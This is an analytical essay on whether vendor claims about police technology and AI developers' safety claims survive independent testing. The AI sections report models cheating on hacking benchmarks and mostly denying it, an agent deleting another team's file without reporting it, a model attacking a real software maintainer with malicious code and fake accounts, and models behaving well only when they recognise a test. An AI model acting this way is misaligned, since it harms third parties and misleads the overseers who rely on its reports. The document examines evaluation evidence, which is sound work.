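In 2022 Axon set a goal of halving gun deaths between police and the public within ten years. According to Axon's database page, the 2022 baseline is 1,201 deaths (1,142 civilians and 59 officers), so meeting the goal means fewer than 600 a year. Axon (2023) announced that the Institute for Intergovernmental Research, a nonprofit research firm, would compile the database with Axon's funding.

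Counting deaths is a great improvement on the Saves Counter, because others can verify a death. But the measure leaves out anyone who dies after a shock. If an officer uses a Taser instead of a gun and the person dies anyway, Axon's figure still improves by one. Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) reports that police used a Taser in about 8% of the killings it recorded that year, or roughly 105 deaths, though the Taser did not necessarily cause them. A count of everyone who died after police used force would include these deaths.

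By the end of 2025, three years into the ten-year period, steady progress would have cut deaths by 15%, to about 1,020. Axon reported that deaths in 2025 were nearly 10% below their peak, but gave no count. Since the peak can't be lower than the 2022 baseline, there were at least about 1,080 deaths in 2025, which is behind schedule.

Campaign Zero's count suggests even less progress. It recorded 1,383 killings by police in 2024 and 1,314 in 2025, a 5% fall. Gunfire was involved in 87% of the 2025 killings, or about 1,143, almost exactly the number of civilians in Axon's baseline. The two databases may define cases differently, so the match doesn't prove that nothing has changed since 2022. The fall of 69 since 2024 may also be chance, because two years with the same underlying risk could easily differ by 100 if killings happen independently of one another.

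Even a clear national decline in police shootings would not show that Tasers caused it, because many other things affect how often police shoot people. The Regional Gun Violence Research Consortium's *RGVRC Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that gun deaths of all kinds in the United States fell by nearly 20% in four years, to about 39,000 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that homicides were still falling on average across 30 cities in the first half of 2026. With fewer armed confrontations, police might shoot fewer people whether or not they carry Tasers. But this explanation is also incomplete, because police killings kept rising until 2024 while other gun deaths fell.

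Campaign Zero's executive director, DeRay Mckesson, attributes the same decline to public pressure on police and writes, "Activism saves lives—the data proves it." The data don't prove that either activism or Tasers reduced the deaths, and Smith did not claim that Tasers did. Police killings rose to a record in 2024, the year after Axon released the Taser 10, so a critic could use the same reasoning to blame the weapon. Experts quoted by News From The States wanted to see a couple of years with fewer killings before trying to explain the change.

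Success stories from individual agencies have the same weakness. In April 2026, Axon gave the Los Angeles County sheriff its first Apollo Award, which is for agencies that have cut police shootings by at least half (Axon, 2026). The sheriff credited the Taser 10, along with training and cameras. Because only agencies whose shootings have fallen can win, readers can't tell from the award whether the Taser 10 reduces shootings. For that, Axon would need to publish the results of every agency that bought it, including any where shootings rose.

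Axon is well placed to organize a better test because it knows when each customer received the Taser 10. The company has said that its database will record whether officers were carrying Tasers, and the National Policing Institute's *Moonshot Research Partner* says that the institute is providing research support for the goal. Agencies that want the Taser 10 could draw lots for early delivery, and researchers could compare shootings at the agencies that received it early with shootings at those still waiting.

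The test would have to be very large. Even if every police department in the country were randomly split into two groups, each with about 600 people shot dead by police a year, the margin of error on the difference between the groups after one year would be about 11%. Counting everyone police shot at, not only those who died, would make smaller effects detectable.

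## Which study designs exposed inflated claims, and who ran them

Closer testing has shrunk most of the vendors' claims about cameras, gunshot sensors, crime forecasts and Tasers, though few of the claims failed completely.

| Product | Claim | Evidence behind it | Design that tested it | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Less force by officers | Little at first, then a trial in Rialto with 25 uses of force | Random assignment of 2,224 officers in Washington | Between 12% less force and 30% more | Benefits in some cities, such as Las Vegas |
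| ShotSpotter | 97% accurate | Edgeworth's audits, which relied on customers to report errors | City audit of police records in New York | 13% of alerts confirmed, 5% unfounded, 82% unconfirmed | Precise location of gunfire in a live test |
| ShotSpotter | Less gun violence | Before-and-after figures and studies with simple comparison areas | Weighted comparison areas in Chicago and Kansas City | No clear change in shootings | Alerts about 90 seconds ahead of 911 calls |
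| PredPol | 7.4% less crime | Regression on the minutes officers spent in marked boxes | Comparison of randomly assigned days in the same trial | Between 7% less crime and 5% more | Better forecasts than the police analysts made |
| Taser | Works 80% to 95% of the time | Company estimates and one study of a large agency | Police records from 12 cities | 55% to 80% | Some people surrender when an officer draws the weapon |
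| Taser | More than 300,000 people saved from death or serious injury | 23 incidents in Dallas | Comparison of states after a court ruling, and a study of Chicago | More police shootings under stricter Taser rules, but no clear effect in Chicago | Tasers may prevent shootings, but nobody knows how many |
| Taser | Rarely causes serious injury | Experiments on volunteers | Physicians' review of 1,201 field uses | 0.25% had significant injuries | The claim itself, though not that Tasers almost never kill |

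Few of the people who ran these tests were disinterested academics. Two of the three Washington researchers worked for the city government. Most of the PredPol researchers held stock in the company, yet their data undercut its 7.4% figure. Reporters collected the police records on Tasers.

Access to data mattered more than who ran the tests, and outsiders often had trouble getting it. Defense lawyers in Chicago needed a subpoena to see which alerts the city had disputed, and The Markup got PredPol's forecasts because the company had left a server unprotected.

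### What each design can find and miss

A large randomized trial can show that an earlier result was probably luck. A trial's size here depends on the number of harmful events it records, not the number of officers or shifts. Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With two equal groups and independent incidents, they need about 75 uses of force to detect a halving and about 2,800 to detect a 10% fall. The Rialto trial recorded 25, and the Washington trial recorded more than 900. Researchers could therefore use the Washington trial to correct Rialto's 52% figure, but neither trial was likely to detect a 10% improvement. A buyer can do this calculation before anyone pays for a trial.

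Researchers can reduce spillover by randomizing whole districts instead of officers, but then they have few units to compare. The Philadelphia experiment had only 20 districts, and its results were very imprecise.

Researchers studying gunshot detection had to use different comparisons for speed and for safety. If the Kansas City researchers had only compared alert times with 911 calls, readers could have mistaken faster alerts for evidence of fewer shootings. The researchers prevented that mistake by also comparing streets with and without sensors. But that kind of comparison fails when something else changes in only one group of areas, as when Chicago opened police intelligence centers in the districts that were getting sensors.

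Audits of records are good at exposing rates inflated by the choice of denominator, such as a ShotSpotter detection rate that counts every alert as real gunfire, or a Taser success rate that counts incidents instead of trigger pulls. An auditor who publishes the raw counts lets readers calculate the rate they need. But auditors can't count outcomes that nobody recorded, such as those missing from Chicago's dispatch records.

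Results are harder to dispute when stored predictions are matched to later events, because nobody can revise a forecast once the crime has happened. This method exposed PredPol's low hit rate in Plainfield, but it also produced a result in the company's favor in Los Angeles, where the algorithm outperformed the analysts. A hit rate is hard to interpret without a base rate for comparison, and it doesn't measure whether patrols prevent crime.

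### Do weaker designs give rosier results?

In 2001 the criminologists David Weisburd, Cynthia Lum and Anthony Petrosino compared studies of criminal justice programs and found that weaker designs tended to produce more favorable results. Welsh, Peel and colleagues describe the relationship as moderate and significant in *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice* (2011). Design may not explain all of the difference in results, since researchers may use different designs for different kinds of program.

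The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarizes work by Cheung and Slavin on 645 evaluations of education programs in reading, mathematics and science. Effects were about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and about twice as large when researchers made their own tests as when they used independent ones. Quasi-experiments also found larger effects than randomized experiments.

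A study's size may matter more than random assignment in preventing inflated estimates. Slavin and Smith examined 185 studies of mathematics programs and found that effect sizes differed much more between small and large experiments than between randomized and matched ones. Their evidence comes from schools, but body camera research fits the pattern, because the Rialto trial was randomized and still gave a misleadingly large estimate.

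Published small studies tend to report better results, partly because disappointing ones often go unpublished. In a trial as small as Rialto's, force has to fall by about 57% for the result to be statistically significant, compared with about 21% in Washington's. If cameras really reduce force by 10%, every trial of Rialto's size that finds a significant reduction would overstate the effect more than fivefold, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

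Unpublished failures probably do not fully explain the effect of sample size. According to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, Neitzel and colleagues found that publication bias, stronger programs in small studies and differences in rigor together did not fully account for it.

Weak designs have also made police technology look worse, as with the unadjusted response times on the map of Chicago after the ShotSpotter shutdown and The Markup's verdict on PredPol. A weak design makes it easier for analysts to find the result they expect, and vendors run more of the studies in which analysts expect success. These few examples can't show how common the problem is, but they are a reason to apply the same checks to critics.

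### When developers evaluate their own programs

In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared studies of the same program, using evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government review of education research. They found effects 1.7 times as large when the developer had conducted or paid for the study. Because the program was the same, the difference can't simply mean that developers who pay for research have better products.

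Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that funds a study will expect a report whatever the result, but a company can leave its study unpublished. Suppose a company commissions four honest evaluations, which find gains of 0, 2, 6 and 8 points, and releases only the best two. The published average is 7, which is 1.75 times the true average of 4. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Wolf and colleagues found.

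In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner gave two explanations for why crime prevention programs often do better when their developers evaluate them. Developers may deliver the program more faithfully than others would, or they may analyze the data in its favor. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that developers may also choose to work with agencies that were likely to do well anyway. They added that independent evaluators can also be biased, because debunking a popular program attracts attention.

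In the 1970s, independent evaluators of an experiment in Kansas City reported that extra police patrols had no effect on crime. The estimated effects on robbery were substantial, but with only 15 patrol beats they weren't statistically significant. A later trial with 110 crime hot spots, which Sherman helped to run, reached the opposite conclusion. The evaluators misread a weak experiment, but that doesn't show they were hostile to the program.

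Sherman and Strang also cite 12 randomized trials of restorative justice, in which offenders typically meet their victims. They helped develop the program and analyzed four of the trials themselves, but the eight that outsiders analyzed found more benefit. This counterexample is weaker than it seems, because Sherman influenced the outside analysis of seven of the eight. In those seven trials, all British, offenders had 27% fewer reconvictions overall. The independent evaluator added that analysis only after Sherman read a draft of the final report and suggested counting how often people were reconvicted, instead of whether they were.

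Counting every reconviction may well be the better measure. But an evaluator who adds the developer's preferred measure at the draft stage isn't fully independent, even with good motives. The two groups of trials also took place in different countries, which could explain the difference without bias.

An experiment could separate bias from better implementation. A city would randomly divide its districts into three groups. One would not use the product, one would use it under the vendor's supervision, and one would use it with only the department's own staff. The vendor and an outside team would then separately analyze the same data, following a plan they published beforehand.

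If both teams find 20% less crime under the vendor's supervision and 8% less under the department's, the gap comes from how the technology was implemented. If the vendor's team finds 20% in both groups and the outsiders find 8% in both, the problem is in the analysis. Neither pattern would reveal studies that a company had withheld. Vendors would have to list every evaluation in a public register before it began to make those detectable.

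Until someone runs such an experiment, a buyer should be cautious about a developer's figure, whichever explanation is right. Even if the developer gets 20% through careful supervision, a city that plans to use the product without that supervision should expect 8%.

The record on police products doesn't settle the matter either. Azadani and colleagues found a gap between company-linked and other studies of Tasers, but it may partly reflect different kinds of study. One of PredPol's founders led the Indianapolis research that undercut the company's advertising.

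### The Evolv scanner

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through weapons scanners that let people keep their coats on and their bags closed. By late 2024 more than 800 American schools had them, according to a Federal Trade Commission complaint. In March 2022 Evolv announced that its scanner had scored 2.84 out of 3 in a "rigorous exercise" at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test. An Evolv vice president called the center a "trusted, fully independent third party."

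The public learned otherwise when the university, according to WCNC Charlotte, mistakenly released a confidential version of the test report in response to a public records request. The request came from IPVM, a publication that reviews and tests security equipment. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test.

A draft agreement named Evolv as the sponsor of the test, for a fixed price that two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also paid for at least two luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The official who ran the test for the laboratory took part in discussions about such sponsorships while the laboratory was preparing its report. The report did not mention any of these payments. Paying for a test does not necessarily bias it, but Evolv also influenced what the laboratory measured and published.

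The laboratory sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria. Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later and a final version the day before the test. At one point a laboratory official wrote that the list was a bit short and suggested adding whatever Evolv liked to show in its sales demonstrations.

The final list had 41 items, by Evolv's count. The scanner got full marks for whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection, and 1.3 out of 3 for detecting knives. If all 41 items counted equally, a score of zero for knives would have lowered the overall result only from 2.84 to 2.81. The public report gave a separate score of 2.7 for detecting weapons and other objects made of iron or steel, but that was an average of eight scores, including the one for knives, so the other seven must have averaged 2.9.

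According to the confidential report, the scanner detected 53% of knives overall and missed some kinds entirely. The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reported that it missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, which works out to 10 misses. With so few attempts, the true detection rate for large knives could be from about 39% to 76%, and even 76% would be too low to be reliable.

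The scanner also detected 92% of very small pistols. NBC Chicago reports two misses, which implies about 25 attempts and a true detection rate between roughly 75% and 98%. The test was far too small to show either that the scanner catches nearly every gun of that kind or that it often misses them.

The laboratory did not test the scanner on laptops, umbrellas and other large harmless objects, which are known to set it off. This omission was more serious because the testers had used one of the scanner's most sensitive settings for knives, according to IPVM. A more sensitive scanner catches more weapons but also stops more people who have none. A useful test would have measured both missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting.

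When the laboratory sent Evolv a draft in December 2021, a vice president replied that "the results appear lower than expected." Evolv's executives then worked through at least 14 drafts with the laboratory. The final versions were a 52-page report that Evolv controlled and a 25-page public report. The public report left out the knife results and the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers." A draft had said that umbrellas and similar items "will" cause false alerts, but the public report said they "may."

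The laboratory resisted once, when Evolv's marketing chief asked the day before publication whether it could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. The laboratory kept the score. It had earlier removed another score that Evolv considered low, saying the evaluators had not observed the feature well enough, but the original draft listed ratings from all three evaluators.

Evolv told IPVM that it never asked for changes to the scores, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing chief's request. It argued more persuasively that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and that prospective buyers could read the full report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Those are good reasons to keep some details private, but they don't justify advertising an average that hides the weaknesses.

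The laboratory said Evolv had only suggested edits and that evaluators approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities." If so, Evolv was wrong to advertise the report as "third party validation." IPVM's word "manipulated" describes the choice of criteria and the omissions better than the individual ratings, because the documents show only one rating removed and none raised.

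The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's system for 13 schools the same month the public report came out. That October, a student carried a large knife past a scanner and stabbed another student several times. The superintendent told the BBC that an internal investigation had found the system was "not designed to detect knives." There is no evidence that the board relied on the public report, but the confidential report contained a warning the board needed.

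The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 and announced a settlement the same day, after a 5–0 vote. It charged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about what its scanner could do. A second charge concerned Evolv's description of a test as "fully independent." *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains the allegation that Evolv had not disclosed its part in designing the test, removing negative findings and sponsoring luncheons. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the charges.

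The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project wants a similar rule for the whole industry, but the order binds only Evolv.

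The remedy let only schools that had signed up between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, or had later added more scanners. A pilot is a poor reason to exclude a school. Staff can learn from it how often laptops set off the alarm, but few students carry weapons in any one month, and staff would seldom learn of a weapon that the scanner missed.

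Schools that canceled owed nothing further but got no refund. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use this part of the law to recover money for past violations. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought even the right to cancel exceeded the agency's power, and Ferguson, who supported it, placed it "on the very edge" of that power. If Utica signed its contract when the board bought the scanners in March 2022, it signed weeks too early to qualify for cancellation.

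### Refusing outside tests

Evolv has refused to let IPVM obtain a scanner to test, according to Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union. Flock, which sells license plate readers, has also refused to let IPVM have a device. IPVM has tested all of Flock's major competitors, yet Flock advertises that its technology performs better than other vendors'. A reviewer can buy an ordinary camera without asking the manufacturer, but a vendor has a say in who tests a device that works only with a subscription and the vendor's own servers.

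Stanley infers from the refusals that the companies lack confidence in their products. That may be right, but a company may also refuse because it distrusts the tester, and IPVM had already published harsh reports about Evolv. Stanley isn't neutral in that dispute, because the American Civil Liberties Union defended IPVM against legal threats over those reports and IPVM thanked Stanley by name. Still, a vendor that objects to one tester can offer its product to another and agree in advance to publish the results.

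A vendor can also misquote a sound independent test. Clearview AI sells police a service that searches billions of photos for a face. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project says the company cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, to claim more than 99% accuracy. But that figure comes from the easier task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. If software wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, comparing a face with a million strangers would produce about 1,000 false matches.

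The group wrongly says that Axon examined the 1,201 Taser uses behind the 99.75% safety figure. Bozeman and colleagues did that study, and Axon quotes it. The mistake makes the evidence look more dependent on the company than it was.

Universities and police agencies also withhold data. The University of Southern Mississippi refused to give NBC Chicago the 52-page Evolv report, and most of the police agencies that Petersen and colleagues asked about injuries supplied no figures. A city can't force a vendor to give a journalist a scanner, but before signing a contract it can insist on access for outside testers and the right to publish their findings.

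## AI developers' safety claims set against outside tests

Besides Tasers and body cameras, Axon sells Draft One, an AI product built on OpenAI technology that turns body-camera audio into draft police reports. According to EFF, Axon says the software cuts report-writing time in half. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* found Axon advertising a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who put the saving at 82%. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes Rick Smith as saying Draft One could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time." Halving report-writing time would free up that much only if officers spent half their working day writing reports.

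These claims are about efficiency rather than harm, which makes them easy to test. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Draft One did not make report writing significantly faster. A trial of that size could miss a saving of a minute or two per report, but it should easily have detected a halving of writing time.

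Testimonials can be sincere but wrong. In a survey that followed a randomized trial in one police agency, 48% of the officers who had used an AI report writer said it saved them time. But as a group, they rated its effect on speed no higher than officers who hadn't used it did.

Later evidence is limited but mostly agrees with the earlier findings. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and dropped it. Their deputy chief said checking the drafts used up much of the time saved in writing them. Ian Adams, who led the trial, told the ACLU that a 2025 study of a different AI tool found an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident.

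Another experiment tested whether AI improves the reports. Ninety-two police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. They gave the AI reports lower marks for accuracy (p = 0.038) but similar marks overall, and approved both kinds equally often. The accuracy result is weak evidence because accuracy was only one of six qualities they rated.

### OpenAI on replies to people in distress

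OpenAI has made a claim that relates much more directly to harm. In October 2025, it announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's default model, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%." The announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covered conversations about psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which a user seemed to be growing emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The update had gone live on October 3, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

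The 65–80% figure is OpenAI's estimate for real conversations. The company also ran the old and new versions of GPT-5 on a set of difficult test conversations, and clinicians compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the test scores and the clinicians' review of more than 1,800 answers. The table converts the scores into reductions in undesired replies.

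| Type of conversation | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in hard tests, old and new GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies, hard tests | Fall in real conversations, OpenAI's estimate | Fall compared with GPT-4o, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% and 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% and 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

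The clinicians found the smallest improvement and were the only judges who didn't rely on OpenAI's automated scoring, but they also used a different baseline. The old GPT-5 scored so low on psychosis that there was room for a very large gain. If OpenAI chose the hard conversations because the old version had handled them badly, almost any new version would have looked better on them.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another about the quality of 71% to 77% of answers, so "desired behavior" is partly a matter of opinion.

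Reducing undesired replies is an improvement, because a chatbot should not encourage delusions. But undesired replies are a process measure, and OpenAI did not measure whether fewer users hurt themselves.

The best-known outside test from that month seems to contradict OpenAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. In *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), the group judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had tested GPT-5 before the October update and through the developer API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

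OpenAI was right that this did not test its claim. The group's result is also uncertain. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 fewer harmful answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o to 26 more. But GPT-5 may well have been worse than GPT-4o at its August release and better after October. If so, some of the 65–80% improvement came from fixing a problem OpenAI had introduced two months earlier.

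To test OpenAI's claim, outside testers would need to run both versions of GPT-5 on the same conversations, with judges OpenAI had not chosen. OpenAI again cited its internal testing as evidence for a later safeguard meant to catch warning signs spread over many messages.

### Anthropic on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low for the models the company had as of July 15. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In February, Anthropic had rated the same risk very low.

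Nobody can check this claim by counting catastrophes. Even if the risk were 5% a year, which most people would consider intolerable, any six months would have a 97% chance of passing without one.

Anthropic supports the rating with an eight-part argument. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that the known kinds of misalignment would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also claims that its safeguards would probably limit much of the damage if it were wrong about misalignment. The remaining parts cover questions such as whether it has considered every important danger and whether someone could deliberately misalign a model.

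Anthropic bases its confidence about unknown misalignment partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. These two kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because models that recognized when they were being tested, and behaved well only then, could undermine both. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations and says such awareness may be more common than it believes.

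METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied on one non-public document, Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight."

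The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

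If they are right about the methods, a rating of "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the risk is low before seeing the rating. If Anthropic's methods would give that rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, the reader should be about 84% sure after seeing it.

The reason METR agreed with Anthropic also matters for later models. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but limited capability protects less with each new model. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A buyer who hears only that METR agreed might assume that the agreement extends to the next model.

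Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company's feedback changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Anthropic treated its reviewers much better than Evolv treated its laboratory, and it deserves credit for letting critics publish. But a right of veto matters even when unused, because the public would probably never have learned of the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

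METR later got much wider access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

Readers can check only part of this in-depth work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Unlike Evolv's laboratory, METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also share its overall conclusions freely. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,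 and outsiders who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

### Whether models do the task they were given

A developer that publishes a test score implies that the model did the task without cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that Anthropic reported near-100% pass rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, without an audit for cheating. In these puzzles, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The scorer checks only whether the text is right, so a model that finds the answer online also passes.

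Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. For example, a US government institute found it in 0.3% of the Cybench logs it examined.

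As with ShotSpotter's accuracy, the denominator matters. Cheating accounted for 37% of passes but only about 15% of all attempts (0.415 × 0.371).

Kouremetis's measure of the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more under some of the warnings than without them, but those increases could be chance, because one extra cheat in 23 tasks adds more than four percentage points to a model's rate.

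The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found cheating on hacking tasks in all five leading models it tested. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This is worse than cheating alone, because a user who can't watch every step has to rely on the model's account of what it did.

Hacking puzzles may encourage cheating, since breaking rules is close to the point of the exercise. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers more ordinary work, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished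 without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an average across 25 scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them to reach 62.8%. Large differences between scores are more informative than small ones. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI can fairly cite its results as outside evidence that its newest models seldom cheat in tests like these, but not as the rate at which they cheat in real work, where the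 opportunities are different.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results because it sells protection for AI systems and benefits when customers worry about those systems. Its own product also appears in the tracker. The change log for December 2 lists a result for another company's model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet," and Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for its safety technology. The same log includes a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, which suggests that Meta, an AI developer, contributed to the test in some way.

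None of this shows that the scores are wrong. Gray Swan sells to AI developers, so it has little to gain from criticizing one of them without cause, and it publishes an independence policy. But it keeps the test scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. Another laboratory could check them under a confidentiality agreement.

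The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the argument for caring about such tests. The argument is plausible, but the tracker can't confirm it because all its scenarios are simulated. An accident in a British test provides some evidence about real targets.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle and left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had all its ordinary training, but the safeguards Anthropic normally puts around hacking requests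 were disabled for the test.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The result comes from one puzzle under unusual conditions, and customers are unlikely to see anything like it in everyday use.

According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic blamed "misconfiguration" instead of misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It did so in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

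In a follow-up, the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so a mistaken belief that everything was simulated probably does not explain the attacks, unless the model treated the warning as part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their improvement may be smaller than it looks.

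### A randomized trial of biological risk

Developers also worry that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers can randomize access to AI and measure how well people perform a step that an attacker would need to complete, though they can't run a trial that counts attacks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic code.

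Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they helped. Because only nine people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled a novice's chance of success. The study would have needed more than 600 people to detect a doubling reliably.

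The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, which suggests some benefit. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but that gap could also be due to chance. A developer who quoted only the core result, or a critic who quoted only the cell-growing result, would be citing a sound trial selectively.

Even a precise null result would apply only to the models the participants used and to their skill in using them. Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. In the exchange with Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards because "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials," which measure how much a model helps people with biological work. He also said the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models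 for weapons.

Amodei's statement doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because the models and probably the tasks were different. The statement omitted the trials' figures, and a company that sells safeguards as part of its product may gain from describing a danger it has under control. But the statement is still a reason not to cite the 2025 trial as evidence about the models of 2026. To get evidence about a current model, researchers have to repeat the trial with it, and if that takes eight months again, the developer will probably have replaced the model before anyone can read the result.

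## How an audit of an AI safety claim could be designed

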